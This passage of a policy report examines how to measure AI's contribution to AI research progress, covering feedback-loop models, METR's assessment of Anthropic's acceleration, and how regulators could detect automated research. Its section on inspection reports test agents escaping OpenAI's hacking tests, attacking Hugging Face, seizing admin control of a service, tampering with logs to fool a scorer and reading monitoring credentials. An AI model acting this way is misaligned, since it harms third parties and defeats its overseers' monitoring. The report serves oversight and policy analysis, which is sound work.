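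A waiting period would instead lengthen the delay, τ. When R is 1.2, adding Amodei's proposed 60 days to a six-month delay would increase the shortest possible doubling time from 1.9 to 2.5 years. In the basic model, R would stay at 1.2, so the feedback would build more slowly but still sustain itself.

Experiments may be a tighter limit than approval. Agents can produce ideas quickly, but the company needs chips and time to test them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. If extra AI labour can't substitute for that computing, untested ideas will pile up. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far one can replace the other. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both of them, describe the findings as inconclusive.

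In a METR experiment, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but their results roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1% speed-up. The agents' results come from a single run on one task, so they are weak evidence about a whole company, but they do suggest that simply running agents for longer brings rapidly diminishing returns.

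AI may also improve only part of the process, in which case the remaining steps limit the overall gain (Amdahl's law). Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which the feedback sustains itself for a while and then stalls at a step that AI can't yet improve. A good enough discovery about that step could start another spurt.

In Burtsev's model, a shortage of chips or power can prevent a company from running a more capable system while leaving R unchanged. But more computing for experiments can raise χ or a, and therefore R. Some algorithmic advances work well only in large training runs. If all advances were like this, progress would eventually stall without more computing, however clever the agents were. Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers may have found such methods because their computing kept growing. If it stopped growing, people or agents might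 look for methods that suit smaller runs.

Money can loosen these limits. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which improve the AI again. The condition then has to include these loops too, and the whole system could sustain itself even if the research loop alone could not. These loops are slower because someone has to build the data centres, and public opposition can stop construction. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures the paper cites from The Economist.

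### Why passing 1 need not mean an explosion

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, separates two kinds of growth that other models often combine: growth that keeps getting faster but stays finite at every date, and what he calls singular growth, which would reach infinity by a particular date. A common equation sets the speed of progress equal to k × A^r, where A is capability and k and r are constants. It gives singular growth whenever r is above 1.

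That result depends on improvements feeding back continuously. A real company has to build and test each improvement before using it to help produce the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period, and their finite gains cannot add up to infinity.

Singular growth therefore requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many generations fit into a finite time. If the first generation took two years, the next one year, the next six months and so on, they would all fit into four years. Even if each generation added only a fixed gain, the total would then grow without limit. No company could keep halving the time it takes to train and test a model indefinitely. Ord thinks it more plausible that automation would first shorten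 the generations, speeding up growth. Once they couldn't get any shorter, growth would continue at a steady but much faster rate than before and eventually level off.

This makes literal infinity less likely, but regulators would still have reason to worry. Ord notes that a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year, with many of the same dangers. That could happen even if the feedback didn't sustain itself.

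### Writing the ratio into law

A statute could impose stricter duties whenever R exceeds 1. That threshold would have a clear meaning and would not move as models improved. It would also exclude routine coding help that has little effect on later research. But R describes a whole research system, and a law has to impose duties on someone in particular.

Burtsev shows that several companies can pass the threshold together when none has passed it alone. Suppose that a gain at either of two companies leads to a further gain 0.7 times as large at the same company and, through published research or staff who change jobs, one 0.4 times as large at its rival. A 10-point gain at one company then leads to 7 points there and 4 at the other, a combined ratio of 1.1, but an inspector looking only inside either company would find 0.7. The companies could bring the combined ratio below 1 by sharing less,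 but this would conflict with the aim of making automated research more open.

The ratio R could also change for reasons unrelated to how a company supervises its agents. A delivery of chips might let the company test more of the agents' ideas and push R above 1. A chip shortage might bring R back below 1 and release the company from the stricter duties, even if agents still directed as much of the research. A high R is a reason to worry about pace, but it is weak evidence of whether people still understand the work.

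An even bigger problem is that measuring R could take years. Burtsev argues that nobody can infer R from the slope of a benchmark chart, because more staff and computing can produce the same slope. An analyst would have to compare how much each improvement helped later research over several development cycles. If a cycle takes six months, four cycles take two years, and R may have risen or fallen in that time. The estimate of 0.6 also relies on past averages, and it would be hard to defend in court if the alternative inputs gave 1.2.

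### The proposal for a rolling test

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proposes diagnostics that could reduce this delay. A company would regularly record its benchmark results and calculate its AI's capability and current rate of improvement. It would then use a moving window of recent data to estimate p, the percentage rise in the rate of improvement that accompanies a 1% rise in capability.

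In the model by Jafari and colleagues, growth runs away in finite time if p stays above 1 by some margin. A company would therefore test whether p is significantly above 1. If it is not, and improvement also stays within ceilings calculated from power and data bandwidth, Jafari and colleagues would certify that the growth cannot run away. An outsider could check some of the inputs, such as electricity use, but the paper does not apply the test to real data.

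The test's main weakness is that it assumes there is no runaway growth unless there is strong evidence otherwise. Noisy data make that evidence harder to find, so a company with poor records would be more likely to pass this part of the certificate. A safety rule should put the burden of proof on the company, requiring it to show with reasonable confidence that p is below 1.

Either version would need a lot of data. The paper gives a formula for the number of independent measurements, m:

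m ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² s² / (d² v)

Here s is the noise in the logarithm of the measured rate, d is how far p exceeds 1, and v is the variance of the logarithm of capability over the window. The z values reflect the acceptable risks of a false alarm and a miss. With p at 1.2, a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of a miss, the company would need about 970 measurements if each rate is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.6 and capability doubles evenly over the window. If capability rose tenfold instead, the company would still need nearly 90 measurements, or more than seven years of monthly results. Measuring daily would not solve this, because results from neighbouring days mostly repeat the same information.

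The value of p also depends on where the capability scale starts, contrary to Jafari and colleagues' claim that such choices don't affect it. Suppose a score rises from 100 to 110 while the rate of improvement rises from 10 to 11 points a year. Both rise by 10%, so p is 1. Adding 100 to every score changes nothing about the AI, but the score now rises from 200 to 210, or 5%, and p becomes about 2. Jafari and colleagues fix a standard scale, and a law could do the same, but the choice of zero could then decide whether a company passed.

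The basic rolling estimate also doesn't hold staff and computing power constant. A company's estimate could rise above 1 because it bought chips faster, even if its agents contributed nothing. Jafari and colleagues give a more detailed calculation that separates some of these causes, but it requires estimates of several more elasticities, each with its own error.

The physical ceilings are more secure, though very loose. One relies on Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit. At room temperature, a one-gigawatt data centre could erase at most about 3.5 × 10^29 bits a second, far more than real chips can. Such a limit helps to exclude infinite growth, but AI could become dangerous long before reaching it. Ord's argument also applies to the certificate as a whole. Whether growth would become infinite depends on how it behaves at levels of capability no one has observed,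 so measurements over a limited period can't settle the question without strong assumptions.

### Using the parts of the calculation

A regulator could still collect some of the quantities behind R without putting the ratio into law. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. If managers expected little from extra researchers alone, computing would probably be the bottleneck. If they later expected more, that would suggest the limit was weakening. The answers would be subjective, but the survey would cost very little and could be repeated every few months.

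Ord proposes requiring frontier developers to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Dates are easier to verify than elasticities, and a steady fall in generation times would give some warning that the feedback loop was speeding up. The law would have to specify which loop developers had to time, because an agent can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, while a new pretraining method may take months to produce a better model.

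A waiting period would set a minimum generation time for the loops it covered. If it covered all of them and companies couldn't avoid it by overlapping their models, it would rule out singular growth in Ord's model without anyone having to estimate R. But it would not limit how much each generation improved.

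## Whether the contribution of AI to AI progress can be measured

Frontier developers already publish simpler figures than the reproduction number, such as the share of their code that AI writes and the share of their research that it leads. A regulator could use some of these figures today, but each covers only part of what AI contributes. The overall pace of progress covers more but is much harder to trace to a cause.

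### Counting code and research tasks

Code is the easiest part of AI's contribution to count. Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This percentage doesn't measure how much the code contributed to AI progress. A thousand lines that tidy up an internal dashboard raise it more than ten lines that make training cheaper. It also leaves out everything researchers do besides coding.

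Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closer to measuring research. It estimates the share of the company's AI research that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does most of a task while a person supervises (level 4 on Epoch AI's scale). Anthropic put the share at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to full automation by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that a very recent rise will continue for more than a year.

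Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so a change in those models could move the index even if the research stayed the same. The index may also count extra work as if it replaced human work. Suppose staff complete 100 tasks a week, and Claude then leads another 35 that nobody would have bothered with before. Claude's share is now 26% (35 / 135), but the staff do as much work as they did before.

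In September 2026, OpenAI reported a milestone instead of a percentage. It announced that by its own measurements it had reached an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the work and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's report on the announcement, over half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed a person to intervene. OpenAI's successes therefore include many tasks that an agent would have failed alone, so comparing them with those of a company that counted only unaided successes would mislead a regulator.

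Epoch AI's list of more than 60 research tasks could give regulators a common measure. Every developer would rate the same tasks from 0 to 5, so a regulator could see that AI leads the debugging at two companies but chooses the experiments at only one. The list also separates routine engineering from the decisions that would matter most in a closed loop. A single total would hide these differences, and it would depend on how the tasks were weighted. If AI led 16 of 60 tasks, its share would be 27% with every task weighted equally. Weighted by staff hours, its share would be 10% if those 16 tasks took up a tenth of staff time and 50% if they took up half.

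A law that used the list should therefore require the ratings for each task and set the weights itself. It would also need someone other than the developer to rate a sample from the developer's records. Even then, the ratings would show how much of the work AI does, not how much it speeds up the research.

### Time horizons on tests and at work

METR's time horizons allow comparisons between very different models because they are measured in human working time. But the tasks need answers that a computer or a grader can check, and some must be too hard for the best model. Few tasks are now that hard. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

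Forecasters have tried to extend the series with capability scores. Among the models METR tested, the 80% time horizon doubled with about every five-point increase on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Todd applied this rule to Anthropic's internal scores to estimate that the best models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours by themselves.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such estimates are badly wrong about real work. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google published in the autumn on how often their agents succeed at tasks inside the companies. He puts the horizon at an 80% success rate at about nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on the ECI are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's. He adds that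 OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than a straight extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

Part of the gap arises because METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and someone who already knows the code can be up to ten times faster. A tenfold adjustment would reduce the 33-fold gap at OpenAI to about threefold. The rest is probably because real tasks are messier than test tasks.

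Naam's figures may understate how useful agents have become, because researchers choose which tasks to give them. If researchers assign harder tasks as models improve, the success rate for tasks of a given length can stay flat even while the agents become much more useful. OpenAI's slow growth may partly reflect this.

His evidence is strong against the claim that agents can already do a week of research alone, but weaker against the claim that AI speeds up research. An agent that succeeds at a 16-minute task four times in five can save a researcher a lot of time if the researcher runs dozens of such tasks a day and quickly spots the failures. Agents with a short horizon at work could therefore still speed up research a lot, as long as people remain closely involved.

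### Speed-up on a fixed task

A controlled experiment avoids the problem of researchers choosing easy or hard work. The experimenter fixes the tasks, randomly assigns which ones people do with AI, and compares the times. METR did this in early 2025 and found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower.

METR started a larger experiment that August with newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they no longer trust the results. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who benefited most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the experiment would understate the speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who volunteered. Some developers now ran several agents at once, so nobody could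 reliably say how long any one task had taken.

The first of these problems will get worse as AI improves. An employer could order its staff to work without AI for a month, but a frontier developer that did so would lose a lot of valuable research.

Experimenters can give agents a fixed problem to solve without human help, as METR did when it had agents speed up the training of NanoGPT. Anyone with the same starting code and computing budget can repeat the test. But the test doesn't measure how well agents choose problems, which may be the part of research where people still matter most.

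*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested more of the research process. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, so the agents could not have seen the answers in training. The agents handled the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A second run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

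Two papers are a very small sample, and both companies have released stronger models since July. The authors also knew their own answers, so they might have judged a different approach harshly. Still, the method is one of the few that test whether an agent can recognise a good result without a score to guide it. It is slow because each test needs a new unpublished question and experts willing to read the answer.

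### METR's assessment of Anthropic

None of these figures measures the pace of a whole company. METR tried to measure that in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse data.

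Anthropic gave METR unusually broad access. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on research agents, staff surveys and internal documents on what agents had done autonomously. It also interviewed about 15 employees. But Anthropic kept particularly sensitive topics out of the interviews and withheld a small amount of relevant data. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

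METR's main public evidence comes from the scores Anthropic gives its models on AECI, its own version of the ECI. METR estimated that these scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends on which models the analyst includes. The technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7x, and METR's figure is higher because it added new models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that these included three whose training finished between July and October. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1x to 2.9x. When METR included every developer's models, it got 1.4x, which it says may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its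 models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

METR combined this with the rest of its evidence and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3x or 3x. Most project staff held this view, but they disagreed among themselves and were less sure how far it applied to broader, less well-defined work.

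METR says the estimate could be too high because AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which makes any later rate look fast. METR adds that the estimate could be too low because some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and because AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

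Anthropic's staff gave much larger estimates in informal Slack polls. They said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and a productivity gain for each person doesn't mean an equal gain for the company.

Anthropic had used surveys less carefully before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February argument that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, and found that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence for it. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had ignored the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated. METR still agreed with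 the conclusion, because of other evidence that had appeared since.

The public cannot check most of the November assessment. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was able to disclose that Anthropic had done this and which conclusions relied on the missing evidence. METR acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that readers must rely on its judgement more than they should have to.

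Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to verify. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he gave commercial sensitivity and the risk of helping competitors as reasons for the cuts, and said the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

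METR estimates, though with great uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. METR is confident that Anthropic did not simply start increasing its training compute faster. Staff told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assistance, though there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

Doubling the overall pace requires a much larger gain in research labour, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Her argument has three steps:

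1. **From progress to algorithms.** Overall progress combines better algorithms with more training compute. If each had supplied half the growth and compute kept its old pace, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If algorithms had supplied two-thirds, 2.5 times would be enough. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.
2. **From algorithms to labour.** Researchers also need computing for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally and the computing stays on its old path, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in algorithms, so between 4 and 9.
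3. **Harder discoveries.** Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough estimate for today is tenfold.

This is close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff reported, and Cotra finds the match surprising given how informal the polls were. The match is only mild support, since her range is wide and METR had good reasons to distrust the polls.

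Her second step assumes that AI labour did nearly all the work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks this is unlikely. If AI let researchers test many more ideas, Anthropic had a strong reason to buy more computing to test them with. He uses an equation from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the computing used for research and experiments. To triple the pace with labour alone, L would have to rise about 7.4 times. If L and C rise by the same factor, both only have to triple, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain and computing for 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80%, attributing 44% to AI and 36% to research computing. The other 20% still has some other cause.

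The assessment is compatible with his argument. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that finding does not cover computing for experiments. METR also found no shortage of experiment computing that would hold back progress over the following year, as one would expect if Anthropic was buying plenty. It names non-AI factors as a reason its estimate of the acceleration could be too high.

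Tadepalli acknowledges that his split assumes Anthropic could keep adding computing at a constant cost. If each extra chip became more expensive, the company would buy fewer, and more of the credit would go to AI. By his calculation, AI's share returns to 80% only if the marginal cost rises about 2.5 times each time research computing doubles. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, looking from outside the company, similarly find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, though they leave AI's share open. Naam adds that part of the rise came from Anthropic catching up with its competitors.

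METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because its agents had more ideas to test, then without AI it would have had neither the ideas nor the chips, and AI caused the 36% as well. An accountant who asks only which input directly produced the progress would credit the chips. A legislature has to choose one of these methods, while economists can use whichever suits their question.

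### What attribution does to a 2x trigger

Suppose progress runs at twice the old rate and AI caused 80% of the increase. Adding AI's share of the increase to the old rate gives 1 + 0.8, or 1.8 times the old rate, so a trigger that required AI alone to double the pace would not apply. Another method compares the current pace with the pace the company would manage without AI. That pace would be 1.2 times the old rate, so AI multiplies the pace by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7.

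The table uses the first method, with METR's estimate and the two figures that would not surprise it.

| Total pace | If AI caused 80% of the increase | If AI caused 44% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.24x | 1.13x |
| 2x | 1.8x | 1.44x |
| 3x | 2.6x | 1.88x |

Only one of the six results is above 2x. If AI's share is 80%, the total pace would have to reach 2.25x before AI's part reached 2x. If its share is 44%, the total pace would have to reach about 3.3x.

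Anthropic's own test counts the total speedup in AI progress, without subtracting the part due to other causes. In Cotra's paraphrase of the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating research, rather than faster growth in computing or other inputs. On this basis, Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

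That reading is reasonable, but both conditions leave room for dispute. The new baseline is the fastest sustained rate, whereas the earlier wording used the 2018 to 2024 average. If Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, as METR suspects it may have been, a fairer baseline would be higher. A baseline 20% higher would reduce METR's 2x to about 1.7x. Tadepalli's argument is relevant to the second condition, because research computing is one of the inputs that the test separates from AI.

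Anthropic's public statements have moved towards the threshold without reaching it. Its August risk report said that AI was accelerating its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

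METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models carried little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In late September, Anthropic's technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x, as Mowshowitz recounts.

Anthropic warned investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the test, but the warning concerns future models, as UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports. Anthropic had not found that any current model had passed the threshold. In the filing, it also admits that it has not always recognised a significant acceleration straight away and may miss one again. A company facing lawsuits from investors has a reason to list every risk, so the warning may be somewhat stronger than Anthropic's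 real view. But the admission also means that Anthropic's own measurements could confirm a crossing only some time after it happened.

The difference between 1.97x and 2x is far smaller than the error in either number, so a law with a 2x trigger would need a rule for handling that error. If the stricter tier applied whenever the confidence interval included 2x, Anthropic would be in it, because METR's interval is 1.5 to 2.8. If the tier applied only when the whole interval was above 2x, Anthropic would be outside it. That would be true even if the central estimate were 2.5x, with an interval of the same relative width.

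### Which figures an outsider could reproduce

| Figure | What someone needs to repeat it | Who could do so now |
|---|---|---|
| Capability index for released models | The models and a set of tests | Any well-funded evaluator |
| Speed-up by agents on a fixed problem | The same starting code and computing budget | Any well-funded evaluator |
| Time horizon of a released model | Long tasks that skilled people have been timed on | A few specialists, less reliably as horizons grow |
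| Success on open-ended research | Unpublished questions and experts to judge the answers | Researchers with suitable papers, a few at a time |
| Share of code, share of tasks led, success at real work | Company records and the exact counting rules | Only someone with inside access |
| Overall acceleration factor | Scores for unreleased models | Only someone with inside access |
| AI's share of the acceleration | All of the above and a model of how research works | Nobody, beyond an informed guess |

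Outsiders can therefore reproduce figures about a model much more easily than figures about a company. This matters because the public evidence arrives late. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could argue that there had been one jump, with Claude Mythos, and no lasting change in pace. Including the unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend. If companies hold back their best models for longer, a regulator that uses public scores will detect an acceleration later.

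A regulator could at least make sure that two inspectors with the same records would arrive at the same company figures. To do this, it would have to fix the baseline period, the tests, the models to include and the rules for counting a success before anyone saw the results. METR's range of 1.1x to 2.9x shows how much these choices can matter even when the analyst is independent.

Settling the rules would not make AI's share of progress observable, because nobody can watch the same company do its research without AI. A law that relied on that share would have to specify how to estimate it, including whether chips bought to test AI agents' ideas count as part of AI's contribution. A law could avoid this question by using the total pace of progress as its trigger, but legislators would have to accept that a company might enter the stricter tier because it had bought more computers.

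## How an outside inspector could detect a crossing

Suppose a law places a developer in the strictest tier once AI agents choose and run most of the experiments behind its next model, or once its staff can no longer explain the important changes. An inspector would need to find out how much computing power the agents use, who makes the decisions, and whether the people who approve the work understand it. The developer holds almost all of this evidence and may not have examined much of it.

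### What OpenAI missed before the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that had escaped from OpenAI's hacking tests attacked Hugging Face, which shows how much a developer can overlook in its own systems. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), METR and Redwood Research identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

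In August, OpenAI published a chronology of what its staff and monitoring tools had noticed.

| Date | What people or tools noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents kept using the board |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
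| 5 July | After agents overloaded a shared service, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the weakness and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
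| 19–20 July | A security tool raised another alert | OpenAI investigated, found the connection and stopped the test |

The warnings did not reach the people who could have acted on them. One team had seen the message board in May and responders found it in June, but in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents still didn't know it existed. OpenAI also had a better monitor than the ones it was using, an automatic reviewer that checks what agents do in its products, but it ran these tests without it. The reviewer flagged many of the dangerous actions when OpenAI later applied it to records of the incident.

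Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned its agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that it had already done so. Hugging Face had noticed first because it was the victim. If a company's agents gradually took over its research, there would be no victim to raise the alarm, so an inspector would have to look for signs of the takeover.

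### Incident reports and staff disclosures

Incident reports require the least access, because the company sends them. From them, a regulator can learn that a safeguard failed and that a model unknown to the public exists. But a company can report only what it has noticed. If the reporting period began at discovery, OpenAI's would have begun about a week after the attack ended.

The law may also not cover the model involved. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not apply to the internal model that did most of the work. The Institute for Progress found a similar gap in California and New York law.

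A regulator that receives a report still has to investigate it. METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff, The Decoder reported. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, but asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, which excluded the missed warnings of May and June.

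Even perfect incident reporting would miss a research loop that worked as the company intended. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over what he described as 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Such a list could reveal a lot about the company's safeguards without showing how much of its research is done by agents.

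Staff can reveal things that are missing from any report, such as a manager's instruction to approve everything. To do this safely, they need protection from dismissal and a channel to the regulator that confidentiality agreements can't block. Even then, an employer may be able to guess who spoke, especially if few people used the model. For example, only a small number of OpenAI staff used the model that led the attack, according to a passage of the company's report quoted by CyberScoop.

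OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), though OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, frightened staff will tell an inspector less. A law that protected only reports to the government would not protect staff who confided in an outside evaluator.

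### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator can notice things that nobody thought to report. The evaluator could read code, follow experiments and talk to staff over several months to learn whether people still choose the research questions or merely accept the agents' suggestions. Anthropic says that its evaluators will be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how it builds and deploys models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

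Outside testers have found new vulnerabilities in visits of only three weeks. METR lists two such exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which its staff tried to defeat the systems that monitor agents inside the company. A Redwood employee took part in the one at OpenAI. Developers have also shared unreleased models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

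An inspector with access to a model may still not learn how the company uses it. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative beyond the setting of the test (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). An inspector looking for automated research would learn more from the company's real projects.

After Anthropic pledged in September to admit evaluators with employee-level access, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. OpenAI signed its first four agreements on 16 November, and Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out their terms:

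- **Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would catch them.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The two organisations have yet to agree on the scope of a second study, on monitoring.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks assessing OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that remain internal.
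- **Goodfire** will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The terms also don't require anyone to establish how much research AI agents do or who approves it, so all four projects could succeed without detecting a crossing.

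Companies also influence what evaluators can publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites sources who said Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. The parties had discussed having company staff observe the evaluators at work, which could discourage employees from speaking freely. Anthropic now says evaluators it has worked with before control their own conclusions and what they publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI says it redacts confidential information without seeking approval over the full text.

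An evaluator may have other reasons to please the company. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, Faculty, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

### Records of who proposed and approved a change

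Software teams normally log each change to their code, with its author, reviewers and comments. If a developer kept similar logs for experiments, data and training methods, an inspector could trace an important change back to its origin and see who approved it and how quickly. The inspector would also need transcripts of the AI agents' work, since a change that came entirely from an agent may be logged under an engineer's name.

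Some of these logs could show a crossing quite directly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a July post by Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. He placed Anthropic at a stage of automation where people step in only for exceptions, and said it was working towards one where Claude starts most of the agents. If Anthropic reaches that stage, accurate logs should list Claude as the source of most of the work.

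Agents can tamper with records, however. During the July incident, they tried hard to alter the logs of their own actions to fool the test's automatic scorer. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors see. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents also broke into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. So an inspector should work from copies of the records that neither the agents nor the teams under inspection can change.

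### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues want independent auditors to question the people responsible for a change, because a log can't show whether anyone understood it. The unit of audit would be a "contribution", such as a new training recipe or a completed experiment, which may include hundreds of smaller changes. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results would answer for all of it, however much AI did.

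The audit resembles the oral defence of a thesis:

1. The auditors choose a contribution, either at random or because they suspect that nobody reviewed it closely, and study it without telling the team.
2. They call a meeting at short notice, so that the team can't learn in a few days what it should have known already.
3. For up to about 90 minutes, staff explain what the contribution does, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and what the experiments found. They can use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer.
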